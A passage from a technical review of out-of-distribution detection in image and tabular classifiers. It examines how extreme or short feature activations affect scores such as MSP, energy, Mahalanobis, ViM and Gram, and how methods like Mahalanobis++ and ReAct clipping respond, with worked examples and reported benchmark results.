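| SUN | 85.89 | 99.09 |
| Places | 82.86 | 98.32 |
| Textures | 85.99 | 91.43 |

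(The paper's table for this test has the headings for SUN and Places the other way round from its main results, which the labels here follow.)

The test shows that the stored statistics fit OOD images badly, but it probably overstates how much this explains. Standardising a unit over any set of images gives it the same mean and spread on that set, so the procedure itself produces much of the evenness. The AUCs also compare familiar images in the original network with unfamiliar images in a modified one, which requires knowing in advance which images are unfamiliar. Sun and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper bound, not a usable detector. Re-estimating the statistics on a narrow group of familiar images would be a useful control, because the scores of those images might also shift.

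A mismatch also does not determine the direction of the error. If u had a standard deviation of 0.3 on unfamiliar images, standardising with the stored statistics would leave their activations unusually close together, with no large values. The mismatch explains why OOD activations are not properly standardised, but not why they skew upwards. Sun and colleagues call their account one plausible explanation and leave the fundamental cause of the skew open.

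Batch normalisation cannot be the whole cause. Sun and colleagues report the same erratic pattern in ImageNet networks that use group normalisation or weight normalisation, neither of which relies on stored activation statistics. Group normalisation computes its mean and standard deviation from the current input alone, and weight normalisation rescales the weights instead of the activations. Their plot shows only the network with weight normalisation, so the evidence for group normalisation is indirect. Clipping large activations in that network raised the average AUC only from 85.4% to 87.5% and lowered the AUC on textures. With weight normalisation, clipping raised the average from 87.6% to 93.8%.

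### What certainty implies about activations

In their Theorem 1, Azizmalayeri and colleagues show that if a network's last layer is linear and scaling up an input drives the softmax probability of one class to 1, then at least one penultimate activation must go to infinity.

Softmax confidence can tend to 1 only if some activation diverges. If every logit tended to a finite value, every exponential in the softmax would tend to a positive number, and no class's probability could tend to 1. At least one logit must therefore diverge. The logits are Wh(x) + b, with W and b fixed, so a logit can diverge only if some activation does.

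This argument supports a weaker conclusion than the theorem's. In the proof, the diverging logit may go to plus or minus infinity, but the theorem requires an activation to go to plus infinity. For example, two classes could have logits 0 and h, where h is the activation of a single unit. If h falls to −1,000, the first class's probability is almost 1, but the only extreme activation is negative.

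A ReLU unit cannot do this because its output is never negative, so the conclusion that extremes are upward holds for ReLU features. It also holds for GELU and SiLU, whose outputs have a lower limit close to zero. It fails for features that can be strongly negative, and a detector that checks only for activations above an upper cutoff could miss the input. In practice, extremes occur on both sides (see "Measuring extreme activations and adding them to the score").

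The converse of the theorem is false, because an extreme activation can accompany a completely uncertain prediction. A unit with the same weight for every class shifts all the logits equally, so its output can be arbitrarily large without changing the predicted probabilities. This matters little for a detector, since the input is probably unusual anyway, but it means that activation size does not measure confidence.

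A more serious limit is that the theorem applies only as confidence tends to exactly 1. High confidence at a finite distance does not require any extreme activation, because many moderate ones can add up. Suppose a network has 100 penultimate units with outputs between 0 and 1, and each has a weight of 0.1 for class A and −0.1 for class B, so that the logit gap is 0.2 times the sum of the outputs:

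| Input | Unit outputs | Logit gap | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 30 units at 0.9, the rest at 0 | 5.4 | 99.5% |
| Unfamiliar | All 100 units at 0.5 | 10 | 99.995% |

The network assigns higher confidence to the unfamiliar input, although none of its activations comes near the maximum of 0.9 for familiar inputs, so no cutoff above the familiar range would detect it. Theorem 1 therefore justifies looking for extreme activations in inputs scaled up without limit, but it has little bearing on an ordinary photograph that receives 99.99% confidence.

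### Evidence that unfamiliar images produce smaller features

In *T2FNorm*, Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2023) measured the length of the penultimate-layer activation vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared activations. In a ResNet-18 with standard training on CIFAR-10, the average length was 6.16 for familiar images and 5.43 for unfamiliar ones. They explain that each active ReLU unit indicates a feature of the training classes, and an unfamiliar image lacks many of these features.

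T2FNorm is a training method that widens this gap. It rescales every penultimate vector to the same length before the last layer, both in training and when the network classifies an image. The detector uses the vector as it was before rescaling. Regmi and colleagues compared it with ordinary training and with LogitNorm, an earlier method that gives the vector of logits a constant length during training:

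| Training | Average length, familiar | Average length, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.16 | 5.43 |
| LogitNorm | 1.90 | 0.69 |
| T2FNorm | 0.90 | 0.15 |

With T2FNorm, vectors for familiar inputs are six times as long as those for unfamiliar ones. This gap is an empirical finding, since the training loss does not require it: rescaling removes the length before the loss is computed.

On the ResNet-18, T2FNorm cut MSP's average FPR95 across nine OOD sets from 53.4% to 19.7%, with no loss of accuracy. When the detector used the rescaled vectors instead, FPR95 rose to 48.7%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the length of the vector. FPR95 fell less on CIFAR-100, from 78.9% to 68.2%, and Regmi and colleagues tested only these two datasets of small images.

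Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, looked one step earlier in the network. In most convolutional networks, a penultimate activation is the average of a small grid of values, which record how strongly the unit responds at each position in the image. In a ResNet-50 the grid is 7 by 7. Averaging discards how the response is distributed:

| Grid of 49 values | Mean | Maximum | Standard deviation |
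|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 at one position, 0 elsewhere | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 at every position | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Hassan and colleagues computed the mean, maximum and standard deviation for each unit in an ImageNet ResNet-50, with textures as the OOD images. In most units, all three were higher for familiar images than for the textures. The gap was wider for the maximum than for the mean. They report the same trend for other networks and datasets. They attribute it to training, which rewards strong responses to familiar objects and leaves weaker, more uniform responses to everything else.

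DAVIS restores information lost in averaging, either by replacing each average with the maximum or by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average. An existing detector then computes its score from the new features. A high peak therefore counts as a sign that the image is familiar, whereas a detector of extreme activations treats large values as a sign that it is unfamiliar.

The results support this most clearly on CIFAR-10, where using the maxima cut the average FPR95 of DICE, a detector that keeps only the most important weights of the last layer, from 30.9% to 10.5% on a ResNet-18. On ImageNet the benefit depended on the network. Adding the standard deviation lowered the FPR95 of SCALE, the best existing detector on the ResNet-50, only from 24.8% to 22.8%. On ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional network, it lowered the FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour score from 67.2% to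 39.4%. Replacing the averages with maxima instead raised it to 80.7%, so the maximum is not a reliable sign of familiarity in every network.

Feature size alone can serve as a detector. In *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022) measured the average size of the positive responses in one block of layers and treated a low value as a sign that the input was OOD. To choose the block without any OOD data, they cut training images into nine pieces, shuffled the pieces, and took the block whose responses weakened most.

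This gave an average AUC of 97.3% with a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, against 92.0% for the energy score. On ImageNet with VGG16, an older convolutional network, it gave 94.1%, against 88.1% for the energy score. Results this good would be impossible if unfamiliar images generally produced larger features in those blocks.

The choice of block mattered because the pattern changes from block to block. In a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, unfamiliar images produced small features in the second-last block but large ones in the last, where they overlapped with those of familiar images. The pattern also depended on what the images showed. Visually simple pictures of house numbers gave small features in every block except the last. Detailed scenes from the LSUN collection gave larger features than familiar images in the early blocks, which respond to edges, and smaller ones deeper in the network.

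Corrupted images can also produce small features. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) applied increasing amounts of rotation or noise to MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. As the corruption increased, each weight matrix in the later layers passed on a steadily weaker signal compared with training images.

Kang and colleagues observed that a network's output drifts towards a constant on unfamiliar images. They trace this to a match between weights and features. The features of training images lie mostly in a small set of directions, and the next layer's weights respond mostly to the same directions. An unfamiliar image produces features that lie partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on a weaker signal. Eventually the constant offsets in the layers dominate, which would explain the drift. They found exceptions, including adversarial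 images.

### Can both findings be true?

The conflict is most direct for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which both groups studied with textures among their OOD images. But Sun and colleagues looked at the upper tail of the unit means, while Hassan and colleagues looked at the majority of units, and a few units can rise while most fall.

Suppose each of 2,048 units outputs 0.5 on a familiar image. On an unfamiliar image, most units drop to 0.4 and a few rise to 1.5:

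| Image | Units at 1.5 | Mean activation | Length of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 | 0.50 | 22.6 |
| Unfamiliar | 60 | 0.43 | 21.3 |
| Unfamiliar | 150 | 0.48 | 25.3 |

Both unfamiliar images have a lower mean activation than the familiar image, and both have some units at three times the normal level. However, one has a shorter activation vector than the familiar image and the other has a longer one. An image's activations can therefore be larger than normal by one statistic and smaller by another.

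An appendix of *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) offers some support for this account. In its plots for a ResNet-50, the features of ImageNet images resemble the positive half of a Gaussian distribution, while those of OOD images resemble the positive half of a Laplacian, which has a heavier tail. If the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1 and the Laplacian has one of 0.8, OOD activations are lower on average (0.57 against 0.80) but exceed 4 about 13 times as often.

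The support is weak because the comparison is by eye and the measurements of Sun and colleagues do not fit it well. In their ResNet-50, 65% of the activations on ImageNet were below 0.50 and 99% were below 2.25. If the activations followed a half-Gaussian centred on zero with 65% of values below 0.50, 99% would be below 1.38. With a half-Laplacian, 99% would be below 2.19. Activations on familiar images therefore already seem to have the heavy tail in that network. It remains plausible that a few strong units are the explanation, but none of these papers tests this by counting extreme units and measuring the length of the vector on the same images.

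The difference between scaled inputs and unfamiliar objects has better support. In a ReLU network without constant offsets, multiplying the input by a positive α multiplies every feature by α. The size of the features is therefore the size of the input times a gain that depends only on the input's direction. Kang and colleagues prove their results for such networks with inputs of length at most 1, so their results concern the gain, while the proofs about scaling in the previous section concern the size of the input. A patient record with one value a thousand times too large can have a low gain and still produce very large features.

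Azizmalayeri and colleagues came closest to testing this difference directly. They took the MSP score of a CIFAR-10 ResNet and added a term for how far activations exceed a cutoff. The AUC rose from 88.0% to 99.3% for detecting images with one scaled pixel value, but only from 88.4% to 88.7% for detecting images from other datasets. This is probably because scaling pushes activations past the cutoff and unfamiliar objects rarely do.

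Azizmalayeri and colleagues used a very high cutoff, 1.1 times the 99.999th percentile of familiar activations. Sun and colleagues clipped at the 90th percentile, which one in ten familiar activations exceeds. Activations that Sun and colleagues call abnormally high can therefore be quite ordinary by the other standard, so the small gain on other datasets does not contradict Sun and colleagues' plots. The noise results are harder to reconcile. Sun and colleagues found large activations with pure noise, while Kang and colleagues found weaker signals when they added noise to images. The two experiments used different networks and different kinds of noise.

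Yu and colleagues partly tested whether architecture contributes to extreme activations. In a standard ResNet-18, each convolution comes before its batch normalisation and ReLU. They argue that normalising with the wrong statistics makes values large, and that the shortcut connections then add these values to the block's output. They trained a second ResNet-18 with the convolution last, after the normalisation and ReLU. The average AUC of their feature-size detector rose from 94.4% to 95.9%, with the largest gain on scenes from Places (84.6% to 90.8%) and a slight loss on textures. This fits their account, but better detection is only indirect evidence about the size of the features.

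There is direct evidence that training affects how long feature vectors are for familiar images relative to unfamiliar ones. Regmi and colleagues kept the architecture and data fixed, and the ratio of familiar to unfamiliar length rose from 1.13 with ordinary training to about 6 with T2FNorm. Because 1.13 is close to equal, the choice of OOD images, layer or statistic may be enough to determine which group has the larger value in ordinarily trained networks.

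## How large activations mislead different detection scores

A large activation can make an input look more familiar or less familiar, depending on the score. Suppose that the activation t of one penultimate unit grows while all the others stay fixed. If wₖ is that unit's weight for class k, the logit of class k is

zₖ = wₖt + cₖ

where cₖ collects the offset and the contributions of the other units. An actual input usually changes many activations at once. If they grow in fixed proportions, the same formula holds, with wₖ as their combined effect on class k.

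### Probability and energy scores

As in the scaling proofs, the logit of the class with the largest weight grows without limit relative to the others, so that class's probability tends to 1 and the entropy tends to 0. This happens even if all the weights are negative, because only the differences between them matter. If several classes share the largest weight, the prediction can stay uncertain.

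The energy depends on the weights themselves. For large t, the largest logit dominates the sum of exponentials, so

energy ≈ −(w_max t + c)

where w_max is the largest weight and c is the constant for the same class. The energy falls in a straight line if w_max is positive, rises if it is negative and levels off if it is zero.

Take the mortality model with logits of 3 for survival and 1 for death at t = 0. In network A the unit's weights are 0.2 for survival and 0.5 for death, and in network B they are −0.5 and −0.2. The difference between the weights is the same, so both networks give the same probabilities:

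| t | Predicted class and confidence, both networks | Energy, network A | Energy, network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Survival, 0.881 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| 10 | Death, 0.731 | −6.3 | 0.7 |
| 100 | Death, 1 − 7 × 10⁻¹³ | −51 | 19 |

At t = 10, MSP still rates the input as more novel than before, because the prediction has only just switched from survival to death. At t = 100, it rates the input as completely familiar. The energy score would flag the input in network B but not in network A.

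Networks like B should be rare. In ordinary softmax training, the gradient for wₖ is proportional to pₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These terms sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of a unit's weights across the classes. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shrinks that sum towards zero. Weights that sum to roughly zero cannot all be clearly negative. With two classes, they are roughly opposite, and if the two logits are exactly opposite, energy and MSP rank all inputs in the same order.

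GradNorm, another score in the tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, classifies an input as familiar if it produces a large gradient of the difference between the softmax output and a uniform distribution. For the last layer's weights, each entry of this gradient is (pₖ − 1/K) times an activation, where pₖ is the softmax probability of class k and K is the number of classes. A larger activation therefore increases the gradient both directly and by pushing the probabilities away from 1/K.

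### Distance scores

The Mahalanobis score responds in the opposite way. Substituting t into its formula gives

MDS = qt² + a term proportional to t + a constant

where q is the unit's diagonal entry in Σ⁻¹. This entry is always positive, and it is the same for every class because the classes share one covariance matrix. The score therefore grows with t² whichever class mean is nearest.

Suppose each class has 256 uncorrelated features that follow a Gaussian distribution. The squared distance from an input to its class mean then averages 256, with a standard deviation of about 23. Moving one feature ten standard deviations from its mean adds about 100, enough to make the input stand out.

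Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) compute the nearest-neighbour score in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* by dividing every feature vector by its length, then measuring the distance to the k-th nearest training vector. Without the division, the distance to every training vector would eventually grow in proportion to t. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet.

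When each vector is divided by its length, an input's vector turns towards a unit's axis as that unit's activation grows, and its distance to a training vector levels off. The distance tends to √(2 − 2s), where s is the unit's activation in the training vector divided by that vector's length. This limit is 1.37 if the unit accounts for little of the training vector (s = 0.06), but only 0.45 if the unit dominates it (s = 0.9). An extreme input can therefore resemble a familiar class that relies almost entirely on that unit, however large the input's activation becomes.

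### ViM, a combination of distance and energy

To compute its score, *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) first moves the origin of the feature space so that the logits need no offsets. It then finds the directions that account for most of the training features, which form the principal space. An input's residual is the part of its feature vector outside this space.

The length of the residual, multiplied by a constant κ, becomes the logit of an imaginary extra class, and the softmax probability of that class is the novelty score. The constant makes the extra logit as large, on average, as the largest ordinary logit on the training data. Wang and colleagues show that this ranks inputs in the same order as

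κ‖residual‖ − log ∑ₖ exp(zₖ)

The second term is the energy. As t grows, the residual grows at rate ρ, where ρ (between 0 and 1) is the length of the part of the unit's axis that lies outside the principal space. The score changes at rate κρ − w_max.

With κ = 5 and w_max = 0.5, increasing t by 1 raises the score by 1 for a unit with ρ = 0.3 but lowers it by 0.25 for a unit with ρ = 0.05. Units that vary strongly on familiar data tend to lie mostly inside the principal space, so extreme activations in those units are the most likely to be scored as familiar.

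ViM can fail badly on adversarial images. With the CIFAR-10 ResNet that Azizmalayeri and colleagues used, ViM and energy both had an AUC of 0.0% on these images, while the Mahalanobis score had an AUC of 98.0%.

### Results on scaled intensive-care records

MSP was one of 16 scores that Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested with their ResNet on eICU records with one variable scaled by α. They averaged the results over 50 variables and three training runs. These are the AUCs without any correction for extreme activations:

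| Score | α = 10 | α = 100 | α = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 47.9 | 30.6 | 13.2 |
| Energy | 46.4 | 28.6 | 13.2 |
| GradNorm | 37.1 | 17.3 | 7.2 |
| Gram | 35.4 | 16.0 | 6.8 |
| KNN | 72.0 | 86.8 | 89.5 |
| ViM | 75.4 | 91.4 | 93.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 77.8 | 91.7 | 93.6 |

All the scores except Gram behave as the formulas predict. MSP and energy have almost the same AUC, as expected if the two logits are nearly opposite. The pattern is similar on a dataset of measurements from retinal images, where MSP fell from 25.6% to 10.5% and the Mahalanobis score rose from 85.9% to 91.8%.

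Mahalanobis and ViM probably score below 100% because scaling has no effect on some records, such as those where the variable is already zero. If 13% of the records did not change, a perfect detector would score 0.87 × 100 + 0.13 × 50 = 93.5%, and the worst possible detector would score 6.5%. On that assumption, Gram and GradNorm rank nearly every changed record as more familiar than the genuine ones.

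KLM uses probabilities but can still detect the scaled records. It compares an input's probabilities with the average probabilities of familiar inputs in each predicted class, so a probability of almost exactly 1 is unusual if familiar patients in that class average, say, 0.95. Its AUC rose from 58.7% to 82.9%.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained a fully connected network on eICU with LogitNorm, which fixes the length of the logit vector. Distance scores were less reliable on this network. As α increased from 10 to 1,000, the Mahalanobis AUC rose from 72.8% to 90.5%, but the KNN AUC rose only from 57.7% to 66.1%. The smaller rise for KNN would be expected if it used length-normalised features.

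ViM fell from 45.9% to 42.6% on the same network. The formula does not explain this fall, because the energy score's AUC rose from 55.0% to 64.7%, and adding a growing residual should have raised ViM further.

### The unexpected failure of the Gram score

The Gram score uses internal features and, as originally defined, should flag large activations. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, Sastry and Oore (2019) multiply the activations of each pair of units in a layer and sum the products over the positions in the image. They repeat this with the activations raised to each power p from 1 to 10, and take the p-th root of each result.

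For each predicted class they record the lowest and highest value of every entry on the training data. An entry inside this range contributes nothing to the novelty score. An entry above the range contributes

(value − maximum) / |maximum|

Low values count similarly. The score divides each layer's total deviation by that layer's average on held-out familiar data, then adds the results across layers.

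Suppose a unit has a single output, which never exceeded M on the training data but equals t > M on a new input. Its product with itself is t² for every power p, because the root undoes the power. The deviation is (t/M)² − 1, so an activation ten times the training maximum contributes 99 for each of the ten powers. Deviations are never negative, so no other entry can cancel this. The Gram score should therefore grow with t², like the Mahalanobis score.

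The falling AUCs contradict this, so the computation may be wrong. For example, the sign of the scores may be reversed. Correcting it would turn the three AUCs into 64.6%, 84.0% and 93.2%, close to the Mahalanobis results for the larger factors. A reversed sign would also explain why Gram still reached only 24.0% at α = 1,000 after Azizmalayeri and colleagues added a penalty for extreme activations, since a quadratic term eventually outweighs a linear one. It does not explain why Gram's AUC rose from 50.8% to 68.3% on a Transformer.

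Numerical overflow is another possible explanation. With p = 10, the calculation raises a unit's activation t to the tenth power and multiplies the result by itself, giving t²⁰, which exceeds the largest single-precision number once t is above about 84. Sastry and Oore stopped at the tenth power partly because higher powers would need extra work to avoid overflow, and the largest activation they reported for a CIFAR-10 network was 6.5. Layer normalisation would protect a Transformer from overflow. But the AUC was already below 50% at α = 10, where few activations should be large enough to overflow. Deciding between these explanations would require checking the code.

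### Short feature vectors that pass as familiar

The Mahalanobis score handles scaled records well, but it can fail on ordinary unfamiliar images. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, its AUC was 99.8% for images with one scaled pixel value and 31.1% for images from other datasets.

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) looked for the cause in 44 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. One of them, the vision transformer SwinV2-B, classified 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly. But with the Mahalanobis score, it accepted as in-distribution 58.2% of the images in NINCO, an OOD collection whose makers had removed images of ImageNet classes. Another vision transformer, ViT-B, was less accurate, at 84.5%, but accepted only 31.3%.

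The lengths of feature vectors varied far more, both within and between classes, than expected under the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score. Under that model, with 1,024 features as in SwinV2-B, the vectors in a class should all have nearly the same length. Longer vectors received higher novelty scores, whether or not the image was familiar.

A short vector can get a low score even if the Gaussian assumption holds. Suppose a class has 1,024 uncorrelated features with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean vector has length 20. The squared distances of familiar inputs from the mean average 1,024, with a standard deviation of 45. The squared distance of the zero vector is 20² = 400. The zero vector is nothing like a typical member of the class, but it is rated more familiar than almost all of them because a smaller distance always counts as more familiar, even when it is far below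 the usual range.

Müller and Hein confirmed the effect of length by multiplying the SwinV2 features of every NINCO image by the same factor, while leaving the ImageNet features unchanged. The detector accepted none of the NINCO images when the factor was 2 and all of them when it was about 0.5. It also accepted all of them when the factor was zero, which made all their features zero.

This explains why the score can miss images that look easy to detect. Plain black or single-colour images often produce small activations and therefore short feature vectors. Of 17 kinds of artificial image tested, there were 10 for which the Mahalanobis score classified at least 10% of the images as in-distribution with SwinV2, and 14 with a CLIP-pretrained ViT. Natural unfamiliar images from NINCO, however, often had longer vectors than ImageNet images, which adds to the conflicting measurements in "Where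 extreme activations come from".

Nearest-neighbour distance has a similar weakness. In an ImageNet network that Sun, Ming and colleagues studied, familiar images had longer vectors than unfamiliar ones, so the distances between familiar images could also be large. Dividing each vector by its length lowered the average FPR95 from about 99% to 38.5%.

### Removing length from the Mahalanobis score

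Mahalanobis++ also divides every feature vector by its length before estimating the class means and the covariance, and does the same to each new input's feature vector. It needs no retraining and no OOD data.

These are some of the results of Müller and Hein. The first pair of columns gives the average FPR95 over five OOD datasets, including NINCO:

| Network | Five datasets, original | Five datasets, normalised | NINCO, original | NINCO, normalised |
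|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6 | 26.7 | 58.2 | 31.3 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 27.8 | 18.8 | 34.6 | 18.4 |
| DeiT3-B | 39.8 | 32.5 | 52.5 | 38.8 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5 | 44.5 | 98.3 | 59.6 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 49.5 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 61.0 |
| ViT-B, augreg | 25.7 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 35.7 |
| ViT-L, augreg | 21.0 | 23.9 | 24.2 | 28.9 |
| Average of all 44 | 42.5 | 34.9 | 53.8 | 42.9 |

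Across the five datasets, normalisation improved the score for 41 of the 44 networks. Mahalanobis++ was the best method for 30 networks, and its average FPR95 was 7 points lower than ViM's. It also failed on none of the 17 kinds of artificial image for the three networks that Müller and Hein highlight.

Two of the three exceptions are vision transformers trained with augreg, a tuned combination of image augmentation and regularisation. Their feature vectors already varied little in length, and length had no visible connection with the Mahalanobis score, so normalisation had nothing to correct.

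The third exception, the ordinary ResNet-50, shows that length can also carry useful information. Normalisation lowered its average FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on images similar to ImageNet's, but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on the more distant datasets.

Müller and Hein attribute the gains to a better fit with the score's assumptions. In SwinV2-B, their measure of how much variance differs between classes fell from 0.26 to 0.12. The familiar images that the detector wrongly rejected also came from 728 classes instead of 634. Random rejections would cover roughly 900 of the 1,000 classes.

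Normalisation also removes the growth with t² that exposes extreme activations. Multiplying all of an input's features by the same factor leaves its Mahalanobis++ score unchanged. If only one unit's activation grows, the feature vector turns towards that unit's axis and the score levels off. The limit may still be high enough to flag the input, since the feature vectors of familiar inputs rarely lie near a single axis. The experiments used only images, so they do not show how well the method would detect a mis-scaled patient record.

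### What a classifier's features leave out

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that no change to the score can solve the underlying problem. A classifier learns the features that separate its own classes, and its training doesn't require it to learn others. Distance scores measure whether those features are unusual, and scores based on logits measure uncertainty about which class to assign, so neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

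A ResNet-18 trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks did so with 95% accuracy, and was then given pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score had an AUC of 53.7%, hardly better than guessing.

Li and colleagues estimated how much information larger networks' features contain by training a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet images from those of OOD images. A real detector could not be trained this way because it has no OOD examples. Even this classifier made errors on ImageNet-OOD, a difficult collection of classes that ImageNet lacks. Its AUC was still more than 5 points below 100% with the largest network they tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data.

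They go too far in calling this remaining error irreducible. A linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, so a detector with a curved one, such as the Mahalanobis score, could in principle do better.

Much of the error came instead from irrelevant directions, which diluted the useful information in the features. When Li and colleagues kept only 32 to 256 directions, chosen using the OOD images, the AUC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, this nearly closed the gap to the linear classifier. But directions chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so they cannot simply be chosen in advance.

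Scores based on logits also have trouble when familiar inputs are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier has good reason to be uncertain about them. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUC of such scores was around 60%. The problem also occurs in language models. For one that judged how two sentences relate, the FPR95 was above 92% on each of two other datasets.

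They also examined several proposed remedies:

- **Bayesian uncertainty:** With a Bayesian last layer, like that of Kristiadi and colleagues, detection got worse as the training set grew, because more data left less uncertainty about the weights.
- **Training on outliers:** Teaching a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about a collection of other images improved detection on most datasets with new classes. But it reduced the network's accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.
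- **An extra class for unfamiliar inputs:** A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unfamiliar class, recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

One of their experiments also complicates Müller and Hein's explanation of why Mahalanobis++ works. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to the features of an ImageNet ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix. Detection steadily improved even though the Gaussians described familiar data less and less well, so a better fit is not enough to explain better detection. Normalisation may help mainly because it prevents short feature vectors from being scored as familiar.

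A theorem by Sun, Ming and colleagues partly answers the objection. They assume that OOD features appear only where familiar features are rare, and are equally likely to appear anywhere in that region. Then a threshold on the nearest-neighbour distance gives the same decisions as an estimate of the probability that the input is familiar. The assumption fails for the dogs because their features lie among those of the cats.

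The objection is weaker for the mis-scaled patient record. On the scaled eICU records at α = 1,000, the Mahalanobis score reached 93.6% and MSP reached 13.2%, although the network computed the logits for MSP from the same penultimate features that the Mahalanobis score used. Those features contained evidence of the error, which the last layer and the softmax converted into high confidence.

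## Clipping and reshaping activations before scoring

A detector can change the penultimate features just before the last layer turns them into logits. ReAct (rectified activations), which Sun and colleagues based on their measurements of large activations, lowers every activation above a fixed limit to that limit. Later methods remove small activations or rescale the whole vector, and several of them beat ReAct by a wide margin on photographs. Some of them keep the large activations that ReAct reduces.

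### How ReAct works

ReAct replaces each activation hᵢ with min(hᵢ, c) and computes the logits from the clipped vector:

z = W min(h(x), c) + b

Clipping does not change the network's weights, and it can be used before any score that uses logits. Sun and colleagues use the energy score by default and set the clipping threshold c to a percentile of the activations on familiar data.

Suppose a network has three penultimate units, two classes and no offsets. The weights are (2, 1, 1) for class A and (0, 1, 0) for class B, and the limit c is 1. One unit responds very strongly to an unfamiliar input:

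| Input | Activations | Logits | Confidence in A | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, original | 1.2, 0.8, 0.5 | 3.7 and 0.8 | 0.948 | −3.75 |
| Familiar, clipped | 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 | 3.3 and 0.8 | 0.924 | −3.38 |
| Unfamiliar, original | 0.2, 0.3, 4.0 | 4.7 and 0.3 | 0.988 | −4.71 |
| Unfamiliar, clipped | 0.2, 0.3, 1.0 | 1.7 and 0.3 | 0.802 | −1.92 |

Before clipping, the unfamiliar input has lower energy than the familiar one, so it looks more familiar. Clipping removes three quarters of the unfamiliar input's strongest activation but hardly affects the familiar input, which then has the lower energy.

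Clipping also caps confidence below 1. ReLU features are never negative, so after clipping they all lie between 0 and c. In the example, the logit of A can exceed that of B by at most 3, so confidence in A is at most 95.3%, however extreme the input. The proof that one class's probability tends to 1 therefore no longer applies. In a network with 2,048 units, though, the cap can be so close to 1 that it makes no practical difference.

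### A model of why clipping helps

Sun and colleagues model each familiar activation as a Gaussian variable with its negative values set to zero. For unfamiliar inputs they use a skewed version of the Gaussian, with a longer upper tail, because they had observed such a skew on ImageNet (see "Where extreme activations come from"). If μ is the peak of the distribution, σ its spread and ε its skew, clipping lowers the average activation by

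(1 − ε)² σ φ(k) − (1 − ε)(c − μ)(1 − Φ(k)), with k = (c − μ) / ((1 − ε)σ)

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. A negative ε means a longer upper tail.

Clipping lowers the average activation more when activations are skewed or widely spread. With μ = 0.5, c = 1 and σ = 0.5, it lowers the average by 0.042 without skew and by 0.137 when ε = −0.4, about three times as much. Doubling σ to 1 without skew increases the reduction to 0.198.

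The step from activations to logits is weaker because it assumes that each class's weights add up to a positive number, so that lower activations mean lower logits. Sun and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every weight can ensure this without changing the predicted probabilities. But this changes the energy, because it adds a multiple of the summed activations to every logit. Without this adjustment, the assumption is unlikely to hold. Each unit's weights usually sum to roughly zero across the classes, so the class totals also average roughly zero and cannot all be clearly positive. Sun and colleagues say their experiments do not need the condition, although enforcing it improved detection.

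### ReAct's results and the choice of cutoff

On an ImageNet ResNet-50, clipping cut the energy score's average FPR95 across four OOD sets from 58.41% to 31.43% and raised its AUC from 86.17% to 92.95%. FPR95 fell from 55.7% to 20.4% on the iNaturalist plants, but only from 53.7% to 47.3% on textures. Clipping helped the MSP score less, lowering its average FPR95 from 66.95% to 58.28%.

The cutoff has to be neither too high nor too low:

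| Percentile of familiar activations | Limit c | FPR95 | AUC | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | none | 58.41 | 86.17 | 75.08 |
| 99th | 2.25 | 44.57 | 90.45 | 75.12 |
| 95th | 1.50 | 35.39 | 92.39 | 74.76 |
| 90th | 1.00 | 31.43 | 92.95 | 73.75 |
| 85th | 0.84 | 34.08 | 92.05 | 72.91 |
| 80th | 0.72 | 41.51 | 89.54 | 71.93 |
| 65th | 0.50 | 74.62 | 74.14 | 67.14 |
| 10th | 0.06 | 74.70 | 57.55 | 1.22 |

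At the 65th percentile, ReAct clips about a third of the activations from familiar inputs, and detection is much worse than with no clipping. At the 10th percentile, it cuts nearly every activation to 0.06, so the features carry almost no information about the class or whether the input is familiar. A system can avoid the loss of accuracy at the 90th percentile by using the clipped features only for detection and classifying the inputs it accepts with the original features.

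Sun and colleagues tested seven percentiles on images of Gaussian noise and chose the one with the lowest FPR95. This was the 90th percentile, which also performed best on the four real OOD sets. Choosing the percentile on noise may not work as well for other networks or kinds of data.

On a ResNet-18, clipping improved the energy score less for CIFAR-10 than for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell from 35.60% to 32.91% and AUC rose from 93.57% to 94.27%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 71.93% to 59.61%.

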